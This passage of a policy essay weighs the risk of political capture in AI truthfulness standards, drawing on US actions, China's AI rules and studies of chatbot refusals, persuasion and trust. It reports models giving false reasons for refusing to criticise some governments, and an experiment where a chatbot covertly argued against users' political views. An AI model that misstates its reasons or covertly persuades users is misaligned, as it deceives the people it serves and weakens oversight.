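Two weeks before Trump signed the order, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots. Somebody had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Trump last and one refused to answer. Bailey suggested that the companies might have broken the state's consumer protection law by presenting their chatbots as neutral, and he demanded internal records about how they selected or suppressed information.

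Bailey treated the ranking as a factual question that the chatbots had got wrong. In Trump's favour he cited facts such as the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem and Trump's Jewish relatives. These are relevant, but no set of facts produces a ranking until someone decides how much each of them counts. An evaluator applying the *Truthful AI* standard could reasonably have objected to a chatbot that gave its ranking with too much confidence, whether or not it put Trump first.

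Bailey did not write to the makers of the two chatbots that had ranked Trump higher, but he did write to Microsoft, whose Copilot had refused to rank anybody. Copilot's refusal did not keep Microsoft out of the investigation, even though *Truthful AI* relies on silence as a safe option for a system that faces a hostile judge.

The federal government took up the same legal theory in December 2025, when Trump signed a second order, aimed at state AI laws. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that an earlier draft said the country's AI rules "must prioritize truth". The signed version instructed the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

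The commission approved its answer by two votes to none and released it for comment in July 2026, as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the reasoning:

1. AI companies have told consumers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to do what users ask.
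2. Consumers therefore expect answers that aim at truth and accuracy.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may be deceiving them.
4. The company can avoid this by disclosing the goal, but the disclosure has to be prominent and lasting. A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough.

Ordinary mistakes do not count as deception under this policy, though a company could still get into trouble for understating how often its system makes them.

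Much of this is sensible. The FTC's theory would cover a shop that advertised an impartial shopping assistant but secretly trained it to praise sponsors' products, and few people would see enforcement there as a threat to free opinion. The theory is also narrower than the *Truthful AI* standard in one respect, because it covers deliberate steering but not careless errors.

The FTC's examples are less neutral than the theory. One is a company that distorts its answers to correct what it believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. Rozen and Godoy reported that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers might break the law (*US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, 2026). All but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, according to *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, a summary by another law firm, BCLP.

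Among state laws, the FTC was most concerned about Colorado's, which tried to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about such things as jobs, housing and loans. Trump's order had claimed that the law could force AI models to produce "false results". *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed it by the time of the FTC's proposal. The FTC had similar concerns about its replacement.

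This claim has some merit. If a model correctly predicts that 12% of a group of borrowers will default, and the lender changes the figure to 9% to avoid a lawsuit, the new figure is false. But the lender could instead keep the prediction and change its lending policy, which is neither true nor false. The phrase "truthful outputs" doesn't distinguish between changing a prediction and changing a policy.

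Three civil liberties groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments* (2026) argue that it would make the government an arbiter of truth. The groups imagine an agency telling newspapers that, because readers expect the truth, any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. They also say developers have no unaltered model to return to, because making a useful chatbot requires choosing which answers to reward. They warn that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers about climate science or vaccines.

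The newspaper comparison is strong but imperfect, because readers usually know roughly where a newspaper stands, while chatbot users may have no idea what the developer rewarded in training. The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expects, that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. That argument is strong against a company that advertised its system as objective, but weaker if the commission infers a promise of objectivity merely from the sale of a chatbot.

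That inference could greatly extend consumer law. The media policy group Free Press (2026) described the FTC's earlier AI cases as being about deceptive marketing of AI tools. If every chatbot implicitly promises objectivity, almost anything it says about history or politics could become evidence of false advertising. American advertising law has stayed narrow largely because it concerns what sellers say about their goods, but chatbots are goods that produce statements on almost any subject.

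The federal government has also proposed extending its truth rule from its own purchases to the private market. In his July 2025 purchasing order, the president accepted that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" what AI models do in the private marketplace. Less than a year later, at his direction, the FTC proposed a policy for that marketplace that draws much the same contrast between accuracy and ideology. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think the purchasing rule "may well be permissible" but object to extending it. The FTC policy was still a proposal when comments closed at the end of July 2026, and a policy statement does not bind the courts.

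### Accuracy and political values in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. One clause required generated content to be true and accurate, and required providers to take measures to prevent false information. No provider could have met the accuracy requirement, because every language model makes mistakes.

The final rules, which took effect that August, are more realistic. They require providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make their systems' output more accurate and reliable. The duty changed from getting every answer right to making a proper effort. Evans and colleagues made a similar change when they limited their rule to negligent falsehoods. The final rules also exempt systems that a company or laboratory does not offer to the public.

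The political requirements did not soften in the same way. Both versions require AI content to respect "core socialist values" and forbid content that promotes overthrowing the socialist system or breaking up the country. The final version dropped a vague ban on content that might disturb the economic or social order, but added bans on undermining social stability and damaging the country's image. It also replaced the draft's ban on false information with one on "false and harmful" information.

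A technical standard from February 2024 shows how officials expect companies to apply the rules. China's cybersecurity standards committee wrote it, and a national standard that has applied since November 2025 takes the same approach. It lists 31 risks, and a provider must test its system against them before release:

| Type of question | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample for a test | Pass mark |
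|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the system should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the system should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of core socialist values. They include subversion, separatism, terrorism, violence and the spreading of false and harmful information. The bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each of these eight, or 400 in all. Only two risks concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers as such, and the standard mentions them for sensitive uses such as medical information. The bank needs only 20 questions on each of those, or 40 in all.

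If a provider includes only these minimum numbers and draws its test sample in the same proportions, 2% of the test questions will concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers and 20% will concern socialist values. Because the standard tolerates 10% failures, a system could fail every question in the first group and still pass, but it would not pass if it failed every question in the second.

The last row of the table concerns questions that a system should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its heroes. A Chinese developer therefore cannot protect itself by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics, as an American developer might. The chatbot has to give acceptable answers on those subjects, whereas *Truthful AI* never requires a system to say anything.

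Accuracy and political values will sometimes conflict. An accurate answer about 1989 would describe how the army killed pro-democracy protesters around Tiananmen Square, but WCCB Charlotte reports that the crackdown is among the subjects Chinese companies must filter out. A developer whose system gives that answer cannot use the accuracy clause as a defence. Secreto compared Trump's order to the Chinese approach, though he called the American method softer. Chilson rejected the comparison because the order does not require or forbid any particular output. Chilson is right about the text of the two countries' rules, which differ greatly.

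### What chatbots refuse to write about governments

Governments may also influence chatbots without giving their developers orders. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looked for signs of this in ten commercial models, including ones from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* also names xAI as one of the developers. Meta created and funds the Oversight Board to review Meta's decisions about online content.

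*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) tested AI models by asking them to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The flyer requests covered ten countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which were classed as restrictive, and the United States, Britain and Japan, which were classed as permissive. The researchers based these classes on political freedom ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation. They ran the tests in March 2026 from an internet address in Australia, where criticising any of these governments is legal.

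On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. They refused 45% of the requests about China. Products from outside China also showed this effect. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude wrote pamphlets against Trump and King Charles but declined to write them against the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand.

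The researchers also asked the models whether people should support or protest against various governments. Refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries. But when the models answered, they more often advised against protesting in restrictive countries, often because it would be dangerous or illegal.

The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. The models may have absorbed a country's restrictions from their training data, or their developers may have been worried about legal risk or about users, since someone who hands out a flyer insulting Thailand's king can be imprisoned. The researchers used few prompts, and models change often. A separate study by scholars at American universities, described in PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, supports the training-data explanation. It found that American models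 are vulnerable to foreign control when they learn from non-English text that governments have influenced.

This study does not directly test the Ministry of Truth objection, because the laws it covers restrict criticism and few of them are truth rules. But it makes the worry about a biased certifier's hidden slant more believable, because a political pattern appeared in products from several competing companies and the researchers could not say where it came from.

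The way some models explained their refusals counts in favour of a truth standard. They cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the flyer when the leader was Trump or King Charles. The *Truthful AI* standard would let them refuse but not give a false reason. An adjudicator could show that the stated policy did not exist by requesting the same flyer about another leader, without forming an opinion of either leader.

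The board also sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom to find out whether officials had asked for changes to chatbots' answers. It asked, among other things, whether the agencies had told AI companies to produce or withhold particular information, or to promote or avoid particular opinions and factual claims. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) reports that no agency provided the information the board wanted.

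Asare-Kyei, a member of the board, writes that the agencies "declined" the requests, but the replies varied:

- Twelve agencies, including all six in Brazil, replied that they did not have the information or had no relevant policy.
- Britain's technology department replied that the search would cost too much, and did not answer a narrower request.
- London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny that it held most of the information, citing national security among other reasons.
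- India's Election Commission cited commercial confidentiality and refused again on appeal.
- South Africa's communications department did not reply.

Most of these replies could mean either that the agencies never contacted an AI company about its chatbot's opinions or that they applied informal pressure that nobody wrote down, like the pressure the plaintiffs alleged in the Missouri social media case. An official truth body that published its verdicts would at least be easier to monitor than informal pressure. Asare-Kyei wants companies to disclose more, and their reports would help check the agencies' answers.

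### How far the cases support the objection

The American and Chinese rules differ a good deal in what they let officials do:

| Rule | What it applies to | Who judges | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | Language models that federal agencies buy | The agency buying the model | Losing the contract and paying removal costs |
| Missouri's letters | Chatbots sold as neutral | The attorney general at first, then a court | An investigation and perhaps a lawsuit |
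| The FTC's proposal | AI systems on the American market | The commission, subject to the courts | An enforcement case |
| China's rules | AI services open to the public in mainland China | The provider at first, then the regulator | Being kept off the market |

In all four cases, officials tied truth or accuracy to opinions they favoured, or set it against opinions they disliked. That supports the critics' claim that the power to decide what is true attracts people who care about the verdicts. It gives less support to their account of how a well-meaning truth body slowly goes wrong, because these rules had a political purpose from the start and so cannot show how quickly an impartial body would stop being impartial.

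Trump's purchasing order supports the objection only moderately. Under it, nobody rules on whether a statement may appear in public, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell its model to everyone else. The government also has to choose its software somehow, and accuracy is a good criterion. The danger is that a company may change its model for all users in order to keep such a large customer. There is little direct evidence so far that this has happened. Researchers could check by comparing how models released before and after the order answer the same political questions.

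The Missouri letters show the temptation more clearly, because Bailey, an elected official, challenged an unflattering opinion of his party's leader as if it were a factual error. Refusing to create a truth standard does not remove the temptation, since Bailey needed only an ordinary consumer law. As in the news distortion complaint against CBS, an official could pressure a company without proving anything.

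If the FTC adopts its proposal and the courts accept it, that would be the best evidence from a democracy for the objection. The proposal would apply to private companies across the country and bring questions about history and race under a law meant for dishonest sellers. China's rules show how bad the outcome can be, but they are weak evidence about its cause. The Chinese government censored newspapers and websites long before it regulated AI, and it would surely have censored chatbots even without an accuracy clause.

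None of these governments adopted the main safeguards from *Truthful AI*. The American purchasing rules give vendors time to fix a problem, and the guidance expires after two years. But no government provides for independent judges or continuous review of old verdicts, or guarantees that a system may express any opinion with a suitable caveat. Having several bodies involved also gave little protection, because Missouri's attorney general, the White House and the FTC all pushed in the same political direction.

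Evans and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody has tried their design. A critic could answer that the governments that would have to adopt its safeguards had the chance to do so and wrote rules without them. I can't rebut that answer for a general standard run by a national government.

 It has less force against voluntary certifiers, which do not need a government to set them up.

These cases are also a biased sample, because political rules get more news coverage than routine ones. The US Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the accuracy of AI software that reads medical scans for years. That is an official accuracy standard for AI, but hardly anybody compares it to Orwell's ministry. It covers one subject, and reviewers can compare the software's answers with confirmed diagnoses. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make a similar distinction. They accept that accuracy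 has a clear meaning for medical diagnosis but find it incoherent as a measure of a chatbot's overall behaviour.

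## Whether a rule on AI speech leaves human opinion free

Even if a government captured an AI truth standard, the standard would restrict only AI systems, and people could still say whatever they liked. Evans and colleagues give this as a reason to expect limited damage, because they think society would keep its ability to consider new ideas.

The stomach ulcer example is a fair test. In the early 1980s, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that bacteria caused ulcers. An AI adjudicator that still attributed ulcers to stress could not have stopped them from publishing. Under the rule as written, it could at most have made medical chatbots add that most experts disagreed, which was true at the time.

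This is a real difference from Ohio's commission, which could refer a campaigner to a prosecutor. But the freedom to state an idea helps it survive only if other people come across it. If most doctors had relied on AI summaries that all satisfied the same judge, Marshall and Warren might have kept talking but reached few people.

### How control could spread from AI to people

Evans and colleagues describe two ways the rule could spread beyond AI speech, a possibility they call "highly concerning".

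The first would extend control to what AI systems think. The standard covers only what a system states, so a system can privately consider an idea that the judge rejects. But if society later expected AI systems to voice all their thoughts for the sake of transparency, the standard would cover those thoughts too.

The second would affect people directly. Employers, customers or readers might come to expect everyone to have an AI assistant confirm what they say. The confirmation would work like a sworn statement, and the truth standard would control what it could say. This seems harmless for a job applicant who claims to have managed ten people, but less so for a columnist who writes that minimum wages cause no job losses. Her assistant might refuse to confirm the claim without a caveat, and readers would wonder why. She could still legally publish, but she would have to explain herself, while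 a columnist with the approved opinion would not.

Evans and colleagues also describe a more likely route, though they present it as a benefit. They suggest that social media platforms or personal assistants might flag or hide posts that a truthful AI system classifies as false. People write many of those posts, so a captured judge could influence which human statements other people saw, even under a rule that formally covered only AI. Platforms already moderate posts, so this would require much less change than sworn statements from everybody's assistant. Evans and colleagues want barriers against effects on human speech, and a simple one would be to let every user turn the filter off.

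### How many people get their facts from AI

In 2021 "Truthful AI" could describe AI-produced text as relatively rare, though it suggested that such text might eventually make up most of the world's meaningful communication.

Many people now read AI answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 figure of more than 700 million people using ChatGPT every week. Many people also read AI answers without opening a chatbot. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran more than 11,000 queries through Google in seven countries, and 42% of the searches in the United States returned an AI answer. Across all seven countries, 51% of health questions and 56% of general knowledge questions returned one.

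News and politics are a much smaller part of this. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 *Digital News Report*. Weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%, according to the University of Oxford, but Press Gazette noted that it was not rising in Britain or the United States. The journalism network GIJN reported that about one in six people under 35 used chatbots for news each week.

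*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Politics, public policy and social issues came up in about 5.75% of these conversations. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

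The limited-harm argument remains fairly strong for political opinion, because most people hear about politics mainly from other sources, which a rule on AI would not affect. It is weaker for ordinary facts, since someone who searches for the cause of ulcers may read only the AI answer. Even among people who use chatbots for news, only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

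### How far a chatbot can shift opinions

A small number of political conversations could still matter if each one changed minds. In the British persuasion experiments described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions.

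In most such experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a chosen subject with a model instructed to persuade them. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

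| | Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Four in ten users of the quiet version never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did mention the subject, its comments were usually brief. Even on people who received its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

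Users also rated the quietly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying this would achieve little and might lose customers.

This is good evidence against the fear that a captured certifier could change a country's politics by having propaganda slipped into conversations about holidays and recipes. It is weaker evidence about conversations in which people raise political questions themselves, where a biased certifier would have the most influence. Companies would also not lose customers over propaganda if every approved chatbot had the same slant, because those customers would have nowhere else to go. And the experiment lasted eight weeks, whereas an official standard could last for decades.

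### Whether approval makes errors more dangerous

Kokotajlo feared that people would believe a captured body's falsehoods because certified systems repeated them. Evans and colleagues accept a milder version of this. People who trust AI statements will base bigger decisions on them without checking, so the occasional falsehood could do more damage. They reply that total harm would probably still fall, because frequent small harms can outweigh rare large ones, and that people can take extra precautions when the stakes are high. But people take precautions when they suspect that something may be wrong, and a certificate gives them less reason to suspect it.

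Nobody seems to have tested directly whether an official truthfulness certificate makes people believe a chatbot's answers. The closest experiment is *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), which asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an adviser. Some learned that a reliable agency had certified their automated adviser as unbiased, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would follow their preferences. Neither assurance affected trust much, but what people then heard about the investment's results affected it a good deal more.

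Experiments with other signals give mixed results:

- Li and Aral showed AI search answers to 4,927 Americans. Reference links increased trust even when the links were broken or invented. People also trusted an answer more when a high percentage of users had supposedly found it helpful, though the researchers had picked the percentages at random.
- Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 Americans a chatbot's answer with a confidence rating, a list of sources, both or neither. The labels made little difference, and that difference largely disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.
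- *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warnings made people trust a flattering chatbot a little less but had limited effect on whether its advice swayed them.

One study found that an official tone made people less likely to accept wrong advice. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested chatbots on 61 community health workers in rural India. On questions with clear answers, the workers accepted 56% of the wrong advice from a neutral chatbot, 90% from one that told friendly stories about colleagues, and only 9% from one that wrote in the formal voice of the health department. Several said that the official style made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew. There were only about thirty answers for each chatbot, the participants were trained workers who could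 spot a mistake, and an official tone is different from a certificate. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people simply believe whatever sounds official.

The best support for the objection comes from an experiment that did not involve certification. Jones and colleagues had 123 students discuss five questions, mostly about physics and probability, with an AI adviser. After each conversation the students learned the right answer. On the last question the adviser always disagreed with the student, and with about half of the students it argued for a wrong answer. It persuaded 96% of those students if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 71% if it had been right on only half of them. These figures come from only 24 and 21 students, and the researchers had chosen questions on which the students felt unsure. But the experiment resembles the case of a certified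 system that is reliable about hats and medicines and wrong about the minimum wage.

Suppose a certificate increased belief in false answers as much as a perfect record did here, an assumption that favors the critics. To keep the number of believed falsehoods from rising, the standard would have to cut false answers by about 26%, since 0.71 / 0.96 is about 0.74. An honest certifier might well manage that in chemistry, but a captured one would not try on the subjects its controllers cared about, so more people would end up believing falsehoods on those subjects.

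But the students were responding to the adviser's record, and an AI system can earn a good record without any official body. If people learn to trust whatever is usually right, every reliable chatbot poses the danger, including one whose owner has private reasons to slant a few answers. This weakens the objection as an argument against certificates in particular, and it gives people a reason to want someone outside the company to check those answers.

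### What unchecked falsehoods would cost

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, some participants saw a chatbot recommend a starting dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol five times higher than the correct one. Others saw bad gardening advice or an incorrect physics calculation. On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated the wrong answers 3.63 on average and the right ones 3.78. They were more sceptical of medical answers, including the correct ones.

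People who can barely tell right answers from wrong ones would gain a lot from a competent adjudicator, who could look up the dose of labetalol without policing anyone's opinion. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to find the right answer.

Distrust of AI systems does harm too. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a careful scientist cannot rely on an AI system's review of the research because the system is sometimes overconfident. Evans and colleagues guess that truthfulness standards could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year by 2030. That figure is based on a consultancy's forecast of what AI as a whole would add to the economy, so it shows little more than that the benefit could be large.

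Accurate AI can also improve people's beliefs on contested subjects. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. People would lose this benefit if a standard made chatbots refuse to discuss such theories, or if chatbots were as likely to promote the theories as to correct them.

But the benefits do not all need the same standard. The scientist needs only a reliable system in her own laboratory, while better-informed voting would probably require truthful systems almost everywhere, as Evans and colleagues point out. A country that confined its standard to medicine, science and products would give up some of the hoped-for benefit to democracy, though perhaps not much yet, since so few conversations with chatbots are about elections.

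### Where people can get a second opinion

People who doubt an AI answer can still look elsewhere. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, though only 14 said they always did. Most often they looked for more information online, read the sources the chatbot gave, or checked what other people had written. Comparing several chatbots was one of the least common methods.

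Comparing chatbots would also be a poor defence against a captured standard if their developers had all trained them to satisfy the same judge. Even without a common judge, chatbots from rival companies can share a political pattern, as the July 2026 study of refusals to criticise governments found.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, are harder for an official body to control. A developer that wanted a certificate might build the judge's slant into such a model before releasing it, but the developer could not retrain copies that people had already downloaded. People could use those copies to compare today's answers with earlier ones. Running a model at home takes some skill and equipment, so most people would depend on journalists and researchers to publish such comparisons. A government could ban the old copies, but it would then be openly restricting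 what people may possess, and could no longer say that its rule applied only to AI speech.

Human sources remain the most important check, and they work best when people later learn who was right. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, participants followed a consistently accurate adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. A patient whose ulcer heals after antibiotics has some evidence against a chatbot that blamed stress, but a voter who accepts a wrong answer about the minimum wage gets no such feedback.
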